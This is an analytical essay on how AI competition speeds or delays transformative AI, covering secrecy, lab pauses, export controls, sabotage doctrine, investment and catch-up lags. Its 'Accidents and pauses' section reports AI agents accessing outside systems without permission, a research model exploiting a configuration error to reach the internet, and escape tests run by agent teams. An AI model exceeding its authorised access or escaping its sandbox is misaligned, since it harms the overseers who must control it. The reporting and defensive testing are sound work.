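A case of the first kind occurred in 1940, when Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish his measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set back the German project, which had many other problems. The secrecy didn't delay the American project, whose physicists knew that graphite would work.

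The main reason to expect a small delay is that AI companies keep secrets badly. Staff change employers and take what they know with them. Releasing a product also shows rivals that something is possible, even before anyone explains how. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. NDTV reports that American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this.

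Secrecy may also increase spending on research, since a company that had to publish every discovery would find it harder to profit from one and might invest less. If so, having several well-funded companies requires accepting some repeated work.

### Accidents and pauses

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside computer systems without permission, and both companies stopped some of their work. These stoppages are the best evidence so far of how long a race might stall after an accident.

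OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on when it discovered a problem on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then fairly quickly allowed this again with restrictions. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have a critical level of hacking ability, and it held back more work until stricter security was ready. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns.

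OpenAI explained the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its own attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company acknowledged “delays to frontier research” but didn't say how long they were. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

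News reports made the stoppage sound broader than OpenAI did. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported a two-week pause in much of the company's model development. OpenAI said in a newsletter that some research and smaller training runs continued, and that the pause did not cover the products its customers use. The newsletter's account is more useful for estimating delay, because researchers who can't start one experiment can often bring forward another.

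OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it halted reinforcement learning and all internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During part of the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, which it fixed before restarting training.

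During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). The next public Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

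Anthropic's stoppages were less clearly dated. It reported three incidents on 30 July and described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its models, briefly paused its own and suspended high-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, the outside tests and most of the training had resumed, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Some high-risk training was still on hold until there was a manual review or a better automatic monitor. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

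In October, Anthropic removed live internet access from all its internal tests of AI agents until it could be confident of controlling them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. In November, it decided to delay the next model's training by at least six weeks, longer than any interruption either company had announced in the summer. That decision was part of a broader effort to slow the industry down, so the full six weeks should not be attributed to an accident.

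OpenAI's two formal pauses add up to 25 days. The total is 50 days if we count the whole period from 20 July to 28 August, when the largest run restarted, plus the 11 days in September. Both figures probably overstate the delay to the company's research, because other work continued. But the 25-day figure leaves out the time its engineers spent moving experiments to more secure systems.

Release dates suggest a similar delay. GPT-6.2 Astra came out between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on when in October OpenAI planned to release it. But GPT-6.2 Astra may also be the better model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of that gain customers would have had in October.

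The first pause had even less visible effect on releases. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported that GPT-6 Astra arrived a little under two months after the previous family of models, and suggested that it might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. The next major model followed 75 days later. That gap was at least two weeks longer than the one before, but developers' schedules vary too much for one comparison to prove anything.

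Precautions can keep slowing research after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a company had to monitor everything and couldn't buy more chips, it would have 83 per cent of its computing power left for research. By the square-root rule, research would then run about 9 per cent more slowly, and a year's work would take 13 months. OpenAI monitors only some of its work, so its actual loss should be smaller. Still, losing a month every year would soon add up to more than the time OpenAI lost in the two pauses.

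These estimates concern one company, but the arrival date of transformative AI depends on whichever company builds it first. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for 25 days, transformative AI arrives 25 days later. If the leader is only ten days ahead, a rival overtakes it and the delay is at most ten days. A close race therefore limits the delay from any accident that stops only one developer. In the summer of 2026, two of the three leading American companies paused part of their training, but Google and the Chinese developers have announced no comparable pause.

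It is also uncertain whether the race caused the accidents. A developer with no rivals might have trained equally capable agents in equally weak test systems, only later. OpenAI was clearly under pressure. Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company's applications chief confirmed it had issued a “red alert” about Google's progress, but denied that this had sped up its releases. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at maximum speed for much longer. That makes further accidents plausible even without a race.

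A much worse accident could cause a much longer halt. In January 1967, during the race to the Moon, a launch-pad fire killed three American astronauts, and the United States flew no crews for 20 months. Three months after the fire, a Soviet cosmonaut died when his spacecraft's parachute failed, and the Soviet Union flew no crews for 18 months. Both countries continued uncrewed tests, however, and American astronauts still landed on the Moon in 1969. If a race raised the chance of an 18-month halt in AI by ten percentage points, it would delay the expected date by 1.8 months.

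Governments might not order a halt after an accident, because they are in a race. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Rivalry makes an accident more likely, but it could also shorten the response. Based on the 2026 record, a reasonable estimate is a delay of one or two months, with a small chance of a year or more.

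### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It would have little reason to do so without the rivalry between the two countries, so any resulting delay is an effect of the race. In the example, a Chinese company needs about 41 months instead of 36 if it has half the computing power it would otherwise have, and about 47 months if it has a quarter.

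Chinese developers have confirmed that the shortage affects them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next reasoning model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. The newspaper said DeepSeek had meant to launch the model in May, so the trouble had already delayed it by about three months. Chinese policy partly caused this delay, because the authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips.

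It's hard to isolate the effect of the controls on other release dates. American policy changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again in July. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese companies had also stockpiled chips, rented computing power abroad and obtained some hardware through smugglers. They also learned to use scarce chips more efficiently, though they might have done this anyway to cut costs.

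The controls have also given China more reason to build its own chip industry. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, roughly $47 billion, and in 2025 officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even though Washington allowed the sales. Chinese manufacturers still couldn't buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, which kept their best chips behind those made in Taiwan. The controls therefore reduce China's computing power over a few years, but they might increase it over a longer period if protected demand helps Chinese manufacturers catch up sooner than they would in open competition with Nvidia.

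None of this delays the first arrival of transformative AI if an American company would build it first anyway. The controls could even bring it forward slightly, because when chips are scarce, those that China can't buy go to other customers. If this gave the leading American company 10 per cent more computing power throughout, it would finish about three weeks earlier in the example.

Export controls can delay the first transformative AI if a Chinese company would otherwise have built it, or if Chinese research would have helped everyone. DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, so controls that slow their work deprive American companies of some useful ideas. American companies might also hurry less if their Chinese rivals were less of a threat, as models of discouraged rivals predict. Both effects are speculative, so the controls probably delay Chinese AI by several months but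 change the date when transformative AI first arrives anywhere by less than a month.

### Sabotage and war

A country that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could try to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of Scale AI) argue that this threat can keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

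They argue that a country controlling a superintelligence could dominate the others, and that a superintelligence nobody controlled would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to prevent any state from making a sudden bid for one. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, go on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. Since a large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage, each country would expect its bid to fail and wouldn't make one. The paper recommends that governments state in advance what would provoke an attack, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

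If deterrence worked as hoped, the delay could last for years, because no country would dare exceed an agreed limit. It could also end quickly if the countries agreed on how to go further together. The argument includes no estimate of the delay in months.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or credible enough. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may not know that a project has become dangerous until it is too late. An important advance might also come from a better algorithm running on ordinary-looking computers. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether attacks could reliably stop a determined country and warn that they could start a larger war. A government would have to take that risk based on a forecast of what an AI system might soon be able to do.

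Two past attacks on nuclear programmes give some support to these doubts, since each delayed the target country but did not make it give up. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2009 and 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium throughout. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 destroyed one route to a weapon, and Iraq then started a larger secret programme.

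AI developers may be more vulnerable in one respect, because they depend on a few very large sites. In the example, an attack that destroyed half a company's chips would set the company back by about six months of growth in computing power. It could make up some of the loss by renting chips elsewhere. The attack would delay the world's first transformative AI only if no rival was close behind, and the attacker would presumably be a rival.

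A war over Taiwan would be far more serious. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. It has begun to make some in Arizona, but in late 2025 those still had to go to Taiwan for the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. A blockade could cut off most of the world's supply of these chips for every developer at once.

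The delay would depend heavily on when a war cut off the chip supply. Suppose the supply of new chips stops for good at month 12 of the 36-month project. The company can keep using the chips it has, but its computing power stops growing, and it finishes in month 64. If the supply stops at month 24, the company has four times as many chips as at month 12, and it finishes in month 41. A war could therefore delay the project by more than two years if it came early and by about five months if it came late. These figures assume that no other factory makes up the shortage, so the delay would be shorter if the war left time to expand production elsewhere.

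Not all of this risk comes from the AI race. China claimed Taiwan long before the race began, and a war could start for reasons unrelated to chips. The race might make a war more likely if Beijing believed that Taiwan's factories were giving America a permanent advantage. Export controls also mean that China would lose fewer advanced chips by disrupting the supply. But a blockade would damage China's own economy, and fear of that should still restrain it. If the race raised the probability of an early cut-off by five percentage points, the average delay would be about 1.4 months.

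### What rivalry adds in money

Very heavy investment works against these delays. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-lasting assets in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The 2026 total is more than 2 per cent of American GDP, while NASA's entire budget stayed below 1 per cent at the height of the Apollo programme. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services and for buildings outside the United States, but private spending is already well above what people usually have in mind when they propose an Apollo programme for AI.

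A company with no competitor would also have reason for this spending, since it would want to sell AI and would need chips to serve its customers, but it could wait for revenue to catch up with its costs. By late 2025, OpenAI was committing tens of billions of dollars to computing power without having made a profit. One of its rivals, Google, had invented the transformer and was still caught off guard by ChatGPT in 2022, according to Malay Mail. Google has since recovered its position by improving its models at great speed.

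The 36-month example shows how much slower investment would have to be without a race for the race to be faster. Suppose computing power doubles every d months. A programme that works S times as fast as one company would from the same start then takes 2d × log₂(1 + 42/(d × S)) months.

| Who does the research | Computing power doubles every | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three rivals that learn nothing from one another | 6 months | 36 |
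| Three rivals that each gain a fifth of the others' progress | 6 months | 31 |
| The same three rivals, with two months of pauses | 6 months | 33 |
| One pooled programme | 6 months | 28 |
| One pooled programme | 9 months | 34 |
| One pooled programme | 12 months | 38 |

With the same investment, the pooled programme wins by five months, even when the rivals share some of their progress. But if ending the race slowed the doubling of computing power from every six months to every nine, the rivals would win by a month. The two tie when the pooled programme's computing power doubles about every eight and a half months, growing 2.7-fold a year instead of fourfold. The comparison favours the pooled programme because it assumes that the programme has no accidents and starts with all the chips that three competing companies have already bought.

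A national project with a large, secure budget might well keep up that rate. A private monopoly seems less likely to, because it could earn good profits from its existing models. The effect of competition on investment therefore matters more than any of the delays except a long halt or an early war over Taiwan.

The investment could also fail. Axios calls the construction of AI data centres the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares. If companies have overbuilt because each feared falling behind, a crash could cut off new funding for all of them at once. But the data centres would still exist, and a surviving company could buy its rivals' chips cheaply and pool them.

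## How long do rivals take to match a new capability?

The leading American companies have recently matched one another's best public models in less than four months, and sometimes in two weeks. The best open-weight models take roughly four to eight months to reach the same level, and the best Chinese models have taken about seven months on average since 2023. These figures depend heavily on how researchers define a match and which tests they use.

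### How to measure a catch-up lag

Researchers measure a catch-up lag by choosing a level of capability and comparing the dates when the first developer and another developer reached it. Epoch AI defines the level as a score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Suppose the chosen level is GPT-5's 150 points. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the first open-weight model above that level is Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, so the lag is 256 days, or 8.4 months.

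Kimi K2.6 was slightly better than GPT-5, though, so this method overstates how far behind Moonshot was when it released the model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, with a score of 153.45. Counting from that date gives a lag of five months, which is too short because Gemini 3 Pro is better than Kimi K2.6. A straight line between the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of just under seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes these three ways of handling models that arrive in steps and prefers smooth lines.

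One pair of models may be unusual, so Epoch averaged over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the two models as matched if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

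This rule can count an open-weight model as having caught up even when its score is lower, so noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch also found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), and that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leaders gain 8 points in about seven months. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the lag than the four months in Epoch's headline.

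### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

The most detailed study of an early case is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, which traced how other developers matched GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. Cottier found that Google's laboratory DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta released OPT-175B, a comparable model that outside researchers could download, after 23 months. It was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, and researchers had to apply for access to it.

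DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, a year after producing it, so anyone relying on publication dates would have put its lag behind GPT-3 at 19 months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months. Both companies seem to have delayed partly because they did not want to give many people access to a powerful model.

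Later lags varied widely. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that DeepSeek-V2 had matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33 days after Sonnet's release. No closed model was significantly better at the time, so open-weight models had briefly caught up. OpenAI reopened the gap that September with its o1 models, the first reasoning models.

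| Reasoning model | Developer | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Grok-3 mini | xAI | 19 February 2025 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |
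| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 6.4 |

These dates show how quickly rivals copied the method, not how quickly they matched the results. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model in the table to beat it on Epoch's index.

Rivals copied reasoning models much faster than they copied GPT-3, probably because they already had most of what they needed. Developers make a reasoning model by further training an ordinary language model, and by late 2024 all these companies had a good language model to start from. DeepSeek-R1 also needed only about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

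Cottier considers the cost of computing power and the difficulty of finding engineers with rare experience the two largest obstacles for developers outside Google that wanted to match GPT-3. The computing became cheaper over time, partly because chips improved. He estimates that it cost $12 million for GPT-3's final training run and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. Rivals seem to copy an advance within months if they already have the chips and engineers it needs, and to take much longer if they don't, though this pattern is tentative because there are so few cases.

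### Lags between the leading companies

First place on Epoch's index changed hands between OpenAI and Google at least six times in the year to March 2026.

| Model overtaken | Overtaken by | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 2025 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 103 |
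| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), December 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), February 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | 14 |

Some of these changes mean little. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but each score is uncertain by several points, so OpenAI and Google are better described as level. Fifty-six days after GPT-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed it, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, and that model scored slightly higher. The race was still close in November 2026, when all three companies released new flagship models within eight days of one another.

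### Lags of open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its 2026 estimate was four months, but the increase is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind, especially as Epoch changed its method between the two estimates.

Tests of hacking ability tend to give longer lags. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude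 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag has shortened.

Other measurements fall in the same range. A study by Lyptus Research found that open models were 5.7 months behind on 291 hacking tasks, The Decoder reported. The length of task that the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has the most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The page also gives a lag of about seven months on an unrelated skill, working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

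An average lag can mislead when one developer makes a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on a hacking version of its index. If open-weight models stay six months behind that trend, they will need about 13 months to match Mythos Preview. A well-funded rival can be much quicker. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI says both models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

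Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. American developers built every model that led Epoch AI's index in that period. Inc. Russia reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American systems.

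Other reports compare scores instead of dates, which makes the two countries look almost level. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, down from 9 in May and 15 earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3 per cent figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with the best Anthropic model, which scored 83.4.

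Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast the leading score is rising. A gap of 2.3 points is a lag of about seven months if the leading score rises by a third of a point each month, but about five weeks if it rises by two points each month. Leading scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy, so a shrinking gap can mean that the test no longer distinguishes between good models.

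The most recent forecast is of a longer lag. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would still be within the range Epoch has measured since 2023.

### How a capability spreads

Publishing a method helps rivals, but the technical details may save them less time than one would expect. Cottier estimates that disclosing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 saves a rival about 8 per cent of the computing power needed to replicate it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that tried to replicate GPT-3, probably saved about a month by copying OpenAI's settings. The lack of suitable published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but it delayed Meta, which had more staff and money, by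 only about two weeks.

Knowing that a capability works can matter more than having the resources to build it. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but they hadn't realised how useful one would be. They started building their own once OpenAI published its results. Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of larger models, another developer would have needed about six more months to make either discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

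Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which knowing that something is possible helps rivals match it. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, and another runner did it less than seven weeks later. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

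Staff moves probably help explain why the leading American companies stay so close, since many of their researchers work in California, which doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Fewer researchers move from America to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that found that, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Important exceptions include Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. The few who return may have a disproportionate effect, because one person who knows which experiments failed could save a rival months.

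Developers can use distillation to copy a model's ability without being told how the model works. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, the largest of the new models (32 billion parameters) scored 62.1 per cent, and the smallest (1.5 billion) scored 33.8 per cent. A distilled model can keep much of the original's ability, but it loses most of it if it is too small.

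In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means using its answers to train their own models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Claude's answers could therefore have helped MiniMax a great deal.

The case against DeepSeek is weaker. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it collected a little over one billion tokens, which would explain only a small part of its progress. It may have collected more from other companies' models.

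Open weights spread a capability fastest, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model on the day of its release. Running it costs much less than building it. For a model like GPT-3, Cottier estimates that the largest realistic deployment costs about 20 per cent as much in computing power as development. Rivals can also study the model and train it further.

Theft could do the same for a closed model. In March 2023, someone posted the parameters of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A thief can also take the knowledge needed to build models. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they didn't seem to have affected the spread of GPT-3-like models. We therefore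 can't learn much from measured lags about how quickly a government could obtain a model by stealing it.

### What followers can't copy

Chips limit what a follower can do with the knowledge it acquires. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a company with a tenth as much as the leader is 20 months behind in computing power. Chinese models are only about seven months behind in capability, so copying, distillation and more efficient research must make up much of the difference.

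Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully make up for having less computing power. Distillation might let a developer nearly match a leader's broad ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A reasoning model also needs to learn through its own trial and error, which requires chips and specially built practice tasks. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and they can copy good ideas from smaller rivals, so followers aren't the only ones who learn from their competitors.

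Copying takes time even when a rival knows what to do. If it requires a three-month training run, the follower needs at least three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Two companies that are already level can match each other much faster because each has usually started its next model before it sees the other's. This explains how OpenAI could overtake Google within two weeks, too little time to copy anything important.

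A follower could still overtake the leader by making a discovery of its own. Epoch AI doesn't rule this out but considers it less likely than a discovery by the leader, since OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed the transformer, reasoning models and many other major advances.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train them more aggressively to do well on public ones. It therefore thinks its four-month figure may be too low, but doesn't estimate by how much.

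The seven-month lag on furniture assembly and the eight months that NIST measured are nearly double Epoch's headline figure. Much of that difference comes from Epoch's generous rule for near-ties, since its index implies six or seven months under a stricter comparison. Practice on public tests might account for only another month or two. AISI's results could overstate the lag, because it didn't adjust its setup to get the best performance from open-weight models.

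Release dates can also misstate how far behind a follower is, because developers hold some models back after finishing them. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes an equal one in August and releases it in September. The releases are four months apart, but the follower was seven months behind. The true lag is the time between releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own.

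Google's apparent lead in the spring of 2025 may have been due to release timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of every released model for 22 days, until OpenAI released o3. But OpenAI had announced results for o3 the previous December, although it changed the model before release. Google may also have had stronger unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell which company had the best model at the time.

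A follower can also match a leader's score and still be less useful. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. A model like this might do as well as the leader on short tasks but fail at a week of real work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

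A lower price can partly make up for a model's lower ability. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts could help with a step that the model completes only occasionally, but not with one that it can never complete.

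A model that is months behind can still do serious damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

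## Does faster copying weaken the race or intensify it?

Faster copying can weaken the race or intensify it. A company that expects rivals to match its work within weeks has less profit to gain from doing that work first. But copying also keeps rivals close together, and companies that are nearly level have the most to gain from a further advance. The lost profit matters more when copying is almost immediate or research is very expensive. So far, the leading AI companies have kept raising their spending even though their followers are only months behind.

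### What a short lead is worth

Economists call it a research spillover when one firm pays for knowledge and others use it. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) explain in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* that if an invention reached every competitor instantly, competition would remove the profit from it and nobody would have a reason to pay for the research. Governments grant patents partly to prevent this. AI companies depend more on secrecy, speed and keeping their staff than on patents.

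Suppose a new capability earns its developer an extra $200 million a month until a rival matches it, and nothing extra after that.

| | 3-month catch-up lag | 12-month catch-up lag |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income from one lead | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
| Profit if the research costs $400 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Profit if the research costs $1 billion | Loss of $400 million | $1.4 billion |

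If the research costs $1 billion, faster copying stops it. If it costs $400 million, it is profitable whether copying is slow or fast, and faster copying may even increase it. Suppose the leader sees no point in extending its lead, so it needs a new capability only when a rival has matched the last one. With a 12-month lag, it runs one project a year and spends $400 million. With a 3-month lag, it runs four and spends $1.6 billion. Its yearly profit falls from $2 billion to $800 million, but the technology advances faster.

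The table also assumes that rivals only copy. Suppose instead that a rival would develop the $1 billion capability itself, and the company would then lose $150 million a month of its existing sales until it caught up. Coming first instead of second is now worth $350 million a month, or $1.05 billion over three months. A company sure of winning would pay for research it would otherwise turn down.

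As Griffith and Van Reenen describe it, Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profits with the innovation and without it. A monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own income, while a firm under pressure has less income to replace. Companies that are behind can have the strongest incentive. Lerner (1997) found that in the disk drive industry, where the highest storage density won customers, firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did.

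### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) puts both effects into one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. Level firms do research to get ahead, and they do more of it when competition leaves them little profit from being level. A follower does research to catch up, but it does less when competition is tough, because drawing level would then bring little profit. The leader does no research, because the follower gets the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances, so another step would not widen the gap.

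More competition therefore speeds up innovation in level industries and slows it in uneven ones. When competition is weak, firms stay level for long periods, so extra competition raises total innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon takes the lead and followers are slow to catch up, so extra competition reduces innovation. As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, in an upside-down U.

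The model also lets a follower catch up by copying, at a rate h, even if it spends nothing on research. The table uses the paper's formulas with the fiercest competition, a leader whose profit is half its revenue, and time measured in years.

| Free copying rate, h | Average catch-up lag | Time the firms spend level | Research rate of each level firm | New steps at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
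| 0 | 29 months | 17% | 1.00 a year | 0.34 a year |
| 1 | 11 months | 56% | 0.41 a year | 0.46 a year |
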